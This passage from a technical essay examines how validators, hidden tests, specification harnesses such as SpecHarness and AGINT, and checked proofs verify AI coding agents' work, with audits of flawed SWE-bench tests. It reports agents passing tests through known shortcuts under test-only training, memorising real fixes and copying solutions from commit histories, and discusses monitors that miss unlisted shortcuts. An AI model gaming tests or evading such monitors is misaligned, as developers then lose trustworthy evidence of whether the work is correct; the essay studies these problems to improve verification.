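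The running example, in which the validator passes 80 of 400 wrong attempts, shows how this happens. Suppose those 80 share a fault that the validator always misses, while it always catches the faults in the other 320. Training makes the kinds of work that pass more common and eliminates the kinds that always fail. The unchanged validator then passes all the wrong work that remains, so its f has risen from 20% to 100%.

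A validator can also become uninformative without making more mistakes, because a model learns little from attempts that all receive the same verdict. Two attempts at the same task get different verdicts 50% of the time when half of all attempts pass, but less than 10% of the time when 95% pass.

The Qwen team trained a model to fix bugs with and without a monitor, using tests as the reward. The monitor read each attempt's full history and lowered the reward if the agent had taken a known shortcut instead of solving the problem. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first column is the sum of the other two, which the paper reports.

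| Training | Passed the tests | Passed with a known shortcut | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the first model, although the second solved one and a half times as many bugs without using a known shortcut. Other researchers have measured lower exploit rates. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman on which this kind of training raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

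The monitor had to change during training because a stronger executor can find shortcuts that nobody had listed. After each stage, the team collected attempts from the current model, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An agent reviewed them for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added any that recurred to the monitor's list before the next stage. The team also had an agent check whether each task's tests matched its instructions, and removed tasks where they didn't.

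The 0.6% figure probably underestimates how often the model takes shortcuts. The same kind of monitor was used to train the model and to score the result, so any shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as legitimate work. Independent evidence would have to come from a different validator or from people checking a random sample.

Rebuilding a validator also takes people and computing time. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running tests as a bottleneck in training. Having a model predict the result before an attempt finishes can save time, but the paper found that such predictions can be sensitive to a change of executor or harness.

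Developers who never train a model still face a weaker version of the problem, because the executor they rent may have learned from tests much like theirs. Each new release may also have learned more about what such tests miss.

### Remedies and their costs

Hidden tests are the most direct remedy, because an executor can't fit its code to tests it knows nothing about. But hiding them also withholds guidance. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but added tests widened the C compiler's gap by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more visible tests help an agent that could do the work but didn't know it was necessary, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

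Hidden tests can also miss whole categories of fault. The compiler that Claude wrote under supervision had passed more than 900 standard test programs, all valid C. SpecBench's hidden tests included invalid programs, and the compiler accepted many that it should have rejected. The payment service needs similar tests of invalid requests, such as one that asks for a refund larger than the original payment.

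Small gaps between visible and hidden test scores also call for caution, because they can arise by chance. SpecBench has on average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests per task. With that many tests, a program with a true pass rate of 90% on both kinds could still have scores that differ by as much as 10 points.

A developer can freeze the tests and the validator's findings by storing their hashes where the executor can't write. This also freezes tests that expect the wrong result, so the executor needs a way to dispute a test without editing it. Someone else has to decide the dispute, and any change to the test should cancel the approvals that relied on it.

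The record also needs protection from accidental loss. In Jing's system, 9.7% of entries disappeared when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31.3% when eight did. A lock that let only one process write at a time stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Without the lock, a payment system could lose the only finding that retries are unsafe.

Read-only access stops the executor from changing the tests and the validator from changing the code, but it also blocks checks that need to write data, such as sending a test payment. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, avoids this problem by running each validator in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files. Most of its validators also retest features from earlier steps. Copying takes time and storage, and a copied database may not behave like the live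 one.

With counterexample feedback, the validator describes what went wrong without showing the executor the test. It might report that after a payment, a new login and a retry, the database held two transactions instead of one. Hamdi and colleagues gave their executors roughly this kind of feedback, as did Sion and April. The executor gets enough information to find the fault, but usually needs more rounds than if it could read all the tests at once.

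Each counterexample still reveals one hidden case, and the executor may repair only that case. Eisenach and colleagues calculate that an answer chosen from three fixed words carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, provided that nothing else, such as its timing, gives information away. Similarly, ten rounds of "pass" or "fail" reveal at most 10 bits about the tests. A counterexample reveals far more, which is why it is useful for repairs. After each repair, the validator should therefore try new variants of the failed case, such as a retry from a second phone. The developer should also keep some tests for a final check whose results never go back to the executor.

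## Can specifications, tests and proofs replace a validator agent's judgement?

Permissions and hidden tests protect a validator from interference, but it can still reach the wrong conclusion. Some researchers therefore propose that agents continue to write code, look for faults and gather evidence, but that ordinary programs with fixed rules, rather than agents, determine what the evidence establishes. For the payment service, the rule could be that the retry requirement counts as completed only after a particular script has sent a payment, logged in again, retried and counted exactly one transaction.

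### SpecHarness turns a specification into checks

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, describe a harness of this kind called SpecHarness. Before the agent starts work, a language model splits the task's instructions into short passages and extracts the requirements, each linked to the passage it came from. A requirement that the harness tracks is called an obligation. An obligation can block the agent only if the specification makes it mandatory and states what to check, the harness can observe the evidence, and a qualified validator exists for it. The agent still reads all the other requirements, but the harness doesn't enforce them. For the payment service, the result might look like this:

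| Sentence in the specification | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A retry never creates a second transaction | Binding: a script retries a payment and counts the transactions |
| Refunds return the full price | Binding: a script compares the two amounts |
| Keys stay valid for a reasonable time | Advisory, unless someone replaces "reasonable" with a number |
| Error messages should be clear | Advisory |

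Li and colleagues' validators are small programs that always give the same verdict on the same files. They tested each candidate validator on seven cases before any agent began the evaluation tasks. Two cases satisfied the requirement, three violated it, one had missing or malformed input, and in one the check failed to run. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files, the candidates gave the expected result in 1,929 of 1,946 cases, and 250 of 278 candidates qualified. The 17 unexpected results can explain at most 17 of the 28 disqualifications, so at least 11 must have had another cause, such as evidence that the harness couldn't observe.

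A validator that rejects all three violations could still pass up to 63% of wrong work, by the formula for zero errors at 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters little for a check that a file exists, because anyone can see from its code what it will do. It matters more for a retry script, which might reject three faulty services and still never try a new login.

A qualified validator returns "passed", "failed" or "error". The harness then checks that the result comes from the right validator, in the right version, and rests on evidence from an approved source. In simplified form, the rule for each obligation is:

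new entry = (verdict, versions, source) if the evidence is admissible and the verdict is "passed" or "failed"

new entry = old entry in all other cases

Therefore, neither an error nor an agent's claim of success changes the record. Ordinary code writes the record here, whereas in LongHorizon-Harness the task selector, which is an agent, writes it.

Each entry lists the versions of the files and other results it depends on. If an executor edits the payment code after the retry check, the entry for that check stops counting until the validator runs again. The agent may finish only when every binding obligation has an up-to-date "passed" result. Li and colleagues made 248 deliberate changes to such dependencies, and the harness marked all 595 affected entries as out of date. When they switched this feature off, old evidence stayed usable after every change.

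For 110 of the 250 obligations, the harness can also refuse a forbidden action before it happens, but for the other 140 it can only check the result afterwards.

### What SpecHarness achieved

Li and colleagues compared plain agents with SpecHarness on SkillsBench and on GuideBench, a set of 1,042 decisions that must follow written guidelines. The figures are averages over seven models.

| Benchmark and measure | Plain agent | SpecHarness |
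|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench: passed the official evaluation | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| SkillsBench: accepted as complete, but failed it | 32.8% | 12.8% |
| GuideBench: passed the official evaluation | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| GuideBench: accepted as complete, but failed it | 13.8% | 6.9% |

On SkillsBench, agents used 1.53 times as many tokens and took 1.24 times as long with SpecHarness, not counting extracting obligations and qualifying validators. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecHarness passed 85.1% of the tasks, compared with 79.3% for VeriMAP, which checks only the agent's final claim, and 78.2% for AgentSpec, which restricts only its actions. Li and colleagues had to adapt both of these methods to the benchmark.

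Fixed rules did not eliminate false passes. The published rates imply that 164 of the 609 SkillsBench runs under SpecHarness failed the official tests, and that the harness had accepted 78 of those 164. Li and colleagues attribute 35 of the 164 failures to requirements that the harness did not enforce, which partly explains the false passes.

They also removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.6 Sol:

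| Version | Tasks passed | Accepted, but failed | Plain agent's successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.1% | 6.9% | 96.8% |
| No control over actions | 80.5% | 11.5% | 95.2% |
| No checks of results | 78.2% | 16.1% | 93.5% |
| No rule for changing the record | 81.6% | 25.3% | 98.4% |
| No qualification of validators | 79.3% | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| No obligations from the skill instructions | 77.0% | 14.9% | 91.9% |

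When the validators were not qualified, the harness accepted slightly fewer incorrect solutions but lost more tasks that the plain agent had solved. The unqualified validators apparently blocked correct work, which is a good reason to test even simple checks.

The 25.3% is impossible by Li and colleagues' own definitions. If 81.6% of the runs passed, only 18.4% failed, so the harness can't have accepted failed work in 25.3% of them. Li and colleagues treat the figure as a sign that the rule for changing the record matters most for preventing false acceptance. The rule may still be important, since any figure between 6.9% and 18.4% would be an increase, but the table doesn't show how important. The plain agents' 32.8% on SkillsBench is doubtful too. The paper says that all their runs ended with an accepted claim of completion, in which case the figure should equal their failure rate of 38.9%.

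SpecHarness also gave agents feedback and chances to repair their work, which the plain agents didn't get. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of feedback, repairs and extra computing.

The system still relies partly on an agent's judgement, because a language model reads the specification. On 14 practice tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol found 77 of the 81 requirements that Li and colleagues had marked. A missed requirement gets no validator, so nothing stops an agent from ignoring it. If the model misreads "retry", the resulting script will apply that misreading every time it runs.

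### AGINT accepts a bug only if it can reproduce it

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, let the agent decide what to investigate but have the harness grade its evidence. In their system AGINT, a required finding is "open" until the agent writes something, "filled" once it has, and "cited" if the text refers to a line of code that exists. It becomes "witnessed" only when the harness has itself run the agent's example and observed the fault, so an agent that writes "I reproduced the double charge" without such a run gets no higher than "cited".

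The harness also controls when the agent may answer. It does not approve a patch if the agent has recorded that a test would fail, and it rejects any answer while a required analysis is missing. These checks depend only on the stored findings and the code, so someone else can repeat them later without running the language model again.

The "cited" grade doesn't show that the agent has understood the line it cites. He and colleagues tested this level of evidence by having agents predict, without running anything, whether patches would pass their tests. On SWE-bench-Live, a set of recent software problems, AGINT raised GLM-5's accuracy from 54.7% to 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 69.5% to 70.8%. On DeepSWE, where each correct patch came with a similar incorrect one, GLM-5's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

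The "witnessed" grade provides much better evidence. He et al. took warnings from two tools that search code for likely bugs, and asked an agent to write a small program that triggered each one. The harness ran the program and confirmed the bug only if the fault occurred at the line in the warning. AGINT confirmed 293 of 475 suspected null dereferences, in which a program tries to use a value that isn't there. An agent with the same model and an ordinary command shell confirmed 253. For resource leaks, such as files left open, the counts were 62 and 58 out of 117. AGINT was also cheaper, at $3.66 per warning compared with $8.83.

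He and colleagues tested AGINT for false confirmations on 142 faulty programs and a repaired version of each. AGINT confirmed all 142 faults and none in the repaired versions, although the agent submitted attempted examples for 138 of the repaired versions. Zero errors in 142 cases is still consistent with a false-confirmation rate of up to 2.1%. Two crash reports that the researchers forged by hand would have passed the crash check if it had been the only check, though no agent produced such a forgery.

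Trying to reproduce a fault can show that code is wrong, but not that it is right. If the harness detects that the payment service stored two transactions after a retry, the service is wrong. If the agent uses up its 12 attempts without causing a double charge, the service may be right, or the agent may have missed the fault because it didn't try logging in again. Requiring a validator to reproduce every fault it reports will therefore reduce how often it blocks correct work, but may not reduce how often it passes wrong work.

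It also still needs a correct oracle, since a harness can just as reliably reproduce behaviour that the specification allows.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. As He and colleagues summarise it, Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) divides the work between an untrusted producer and a small program that checks the producer's certificate. The producer does the difficult search for a proof, and the checker only confirms that each step follows.

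The agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* applied this idea to solvers, programs that determine whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. A developer might use a solver to check whether any sequence of requests makes a model of the payment service store two transactions with the same key. If such a sequence exists, the solver can return it for the developer to try. If none exists, the developer has nothing to try, so the solver has to supply a certificate that justifies its answer.

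Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and the conditions are:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The four conditions can't all hold, and a certificate can show this in two steps. The first step concludes that x is true, citing conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step concludes that there is a contradiction, citing the first step and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 fails. The checker follows the cited conditions in order, so it never has to search for the argument.

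Checkers can have bugs too. The project found that lrat-check, an existing checker, accepted a final step without a valid justification and so wrongly reported that conditions were contradictory. The agents therefore proved, for each of their own checkers, that if it accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true.

The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, built nearly every checker twice. They wrote one version in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small core checks every theorem. They wrote a faster version in Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

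Verus trusts a solver called z3, so verifying the checkers with Verus would have meant trusting an unchecked solver again. The agents modified z3 to produce certificates and then checked every answer that Verus had relied on. All 3,726 passed, including those used to verify the checkers. But these answers came from the three checkers and 17 example programs made by the same developer or agents, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would work on other people's code. For another solver, clingo, both checkers accepted certificates for 15,662 of 15,693 answers.

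Checking the z3 answers took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for the original verification, so it roughly doubled the running time. It also took a great deal of code. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and the Rust checker for z3's certificates alone has 45,908 lines. People don't need to trust all these lines, because other tools check them, but they do need to trust some parts of the system:

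| Removed from the trusted base | Still in the trusted base |
|---|---|
| The solvers' answers and certificates | The specifications |
| The agents' code, tests and reports | Isabelle's core and the compilers |
| The last step of Verus's translation into z3's language | The earlier steps of that translation |
| The programs that match answers with certificates | The programs that read the input and print the verdict |

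A verified program can still print the wrong verdict if its theorem doesn't cover the output. In one test, swapping two calls made a proof checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and Verus still accepted the program. The agents then extended the proof to cover which verdict the program chooses, but the few lines that print it are still trusted without proof.

Specifications are harder to protect. The specification for the translation step failed four of its six reviews, even though it had fully passed the automatic check each time. A flaw found in one of those reviews would have let a false proof through as both validated and certified. The reviewers were agents in separate conversations, but almost all ran on the model that had written the code, so they may have missed the same errors it did. In tests with planted defects, the proven checkers accepted no false proofs, but the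 ordinary software that enforced the project's rules had gaps that needed repair.

In the notation used earlier, the theorem implies that f is zero as long as the trusted base is sound. It does not constrain s, since a checker that rejected every certificate would also satisfy the theorem.

### Fixed tests can be wrong

Most software has tests instead of proofs, and a test can run the same way every time and still be wrong. Two audits of well-known benchmarks show how often even carefully selected tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified uses the tests that developers wrote for their own bug fix to check whether an agent's fix is correct. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept for the benchmark.

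For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of these problems, with at least six reviewers for each. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentions |
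| The tests require extra behaviour | 18.8% | The description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 138 problems were the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason a model might fail, so flaws may be more common among these problems than in the full set of 500. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed.

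A flawed test can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The test for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the later version of the software that had introduced it. The model seems to have passed that test because it had memorized the real fix.

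OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some tests are too strict, and some instructions omit or contradict what the tests require. Other tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

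Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but a model that failed all the broken tasks could score only about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed about a third of them or more, perhaps because of weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

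Estimates of how many tasks are flawed differ. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also counts tasks whose tests are too weak.

These rates probably overstate the danger for a new project. The developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and the benchmarks reused them to judge other fixes. Tests based on a specification should do better, and false oracles were rare in Sion and April's experiment. However, even one false oracle can block every version of a correct program.

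### Meeting the specification isn't enough

Even a correct proof can leave the payment service charging customers twice. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an accepted program can turn out to be wrong:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | The program breaks a written requirement, and the validator misses it | Keys are tied to the login session, and no test logs in again |
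| Requirement gap | The written requirements differ from what people want | Nobody has said what should happen if a customer taps "pay" twice by accident |
| Model gap | The assumed conditions differ from the real ones | The proof assumes that a retry carries the old key, but a new phone app creates a fresh one each time |

A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. A proof that the service never stores two transactions with the same key still holds when the faulty phone app sends two keys for one payment and the customer pays twice.

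Both of the other gaps affected the key-value store that didn't store its values. Nobody had written down that it must store whatever its users supply, and the benchmark's values were more predictable than real ones. A better specification or more realistic test data alone would have closed only one of these gaps.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the requirement and model gaps as closed. People find it easier to recognise unacceptable behaviour than to state a rule for it in advance, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to specify that a store must store things. People also learn what they want by using a system. In one of their examples, an agent pays out the first four-figure refund before someone realises that large refunds need human approval. The world also changes, as when a software update alters the memory available to a program that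 used to run correctly.

This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies mainly to software whose surroundings change. The conditions around a circuit that adds two small numbers are much easier to write down. For systems whose conditions are harder to specify, Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop in which people use evidence from the running system to revise the requirements, assumptions and tests. The payment company, for example, could look for customers who pay the same amount twice within a few minutes under different keys, and ask some of them whether they meant to pay twice.

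### What this leaves to people

*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) proposes that agents write the code and programs check it, so that people could stop reading code and maintain only the specification. In one demonstration, a language model generated ten access-control programs from the same specification, each without seeing the others. The programs were in LLVM, a low-level language designed for compilers, and all ten passed the same tests, which included 1,000 random requests. This result is encouraging for small, precisely specified programs, but all ten could share a mistake that the tests don't cover. Under Di Santi's proposal, people would still formulate the requirements, choose the constraints, assess the evidence and step in when the checks are inadequate.

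*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that developers should inspect evidence instead of code, because agents produce too much code for anyone to read. Developers would look at whether the work meets its requirements, what justified the main decisions, and what remains uncertain. The paper offers no data on whether people who inspect evidence make better decisions than people who read code. The proposal also depends on who selects the evidence. An agent that writes its own summary can leave out a failed test, whereas a harness can include every result automatically.

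SpecHarness provides limited support. In a set of failed SkillsBench tasks, 96.2% of the reports based on its records identified the requirement, the condition that failed and what to repair, compared with 42.5% of reports based on a plain agent's history. These figures cover only the reports' contents, so they don't measure what a reader would conclude from them.

The benchmark audits give some idea of how well people review tests. Three experts had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 were flawed. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers reported more broken tasks than the agents did, and more weak tests in particular, so people may notice gaps that agents overlook. But these reviewers were checking problems and tests, often with a known solution available, so the audits don't show how often a busy developer would catch an agent's mistake in new code, or notice that a convincing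 set of test results omits an important case.

For the payment service, somebody first has to approve the specification. Since people judge examples more easily than rules, the developer should show the approver cases along with the text, such as a customer who buys two coffees within a minute and pays for both. Somebody also has to settle the questions the specification leaves open, including whether a key may be empty and how long the service keeps it. An agent can find such questions, as Sion and April's validator did, but it has no authority to decide what the company owes its customers.

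The company then has to decide which risks to accept. Before the release, the person responsible should see a list of what the evidence leaves uncertain. The list might show that the proof holds only if phones reuse their keys, that nobody has tested a server crash between storing a payment and storing its key, and that the validator could still be passing up to 5% of wrong programs. That person may release the service anyway, perhaps with a limit on payment size, or wait until someone has tested the crash.
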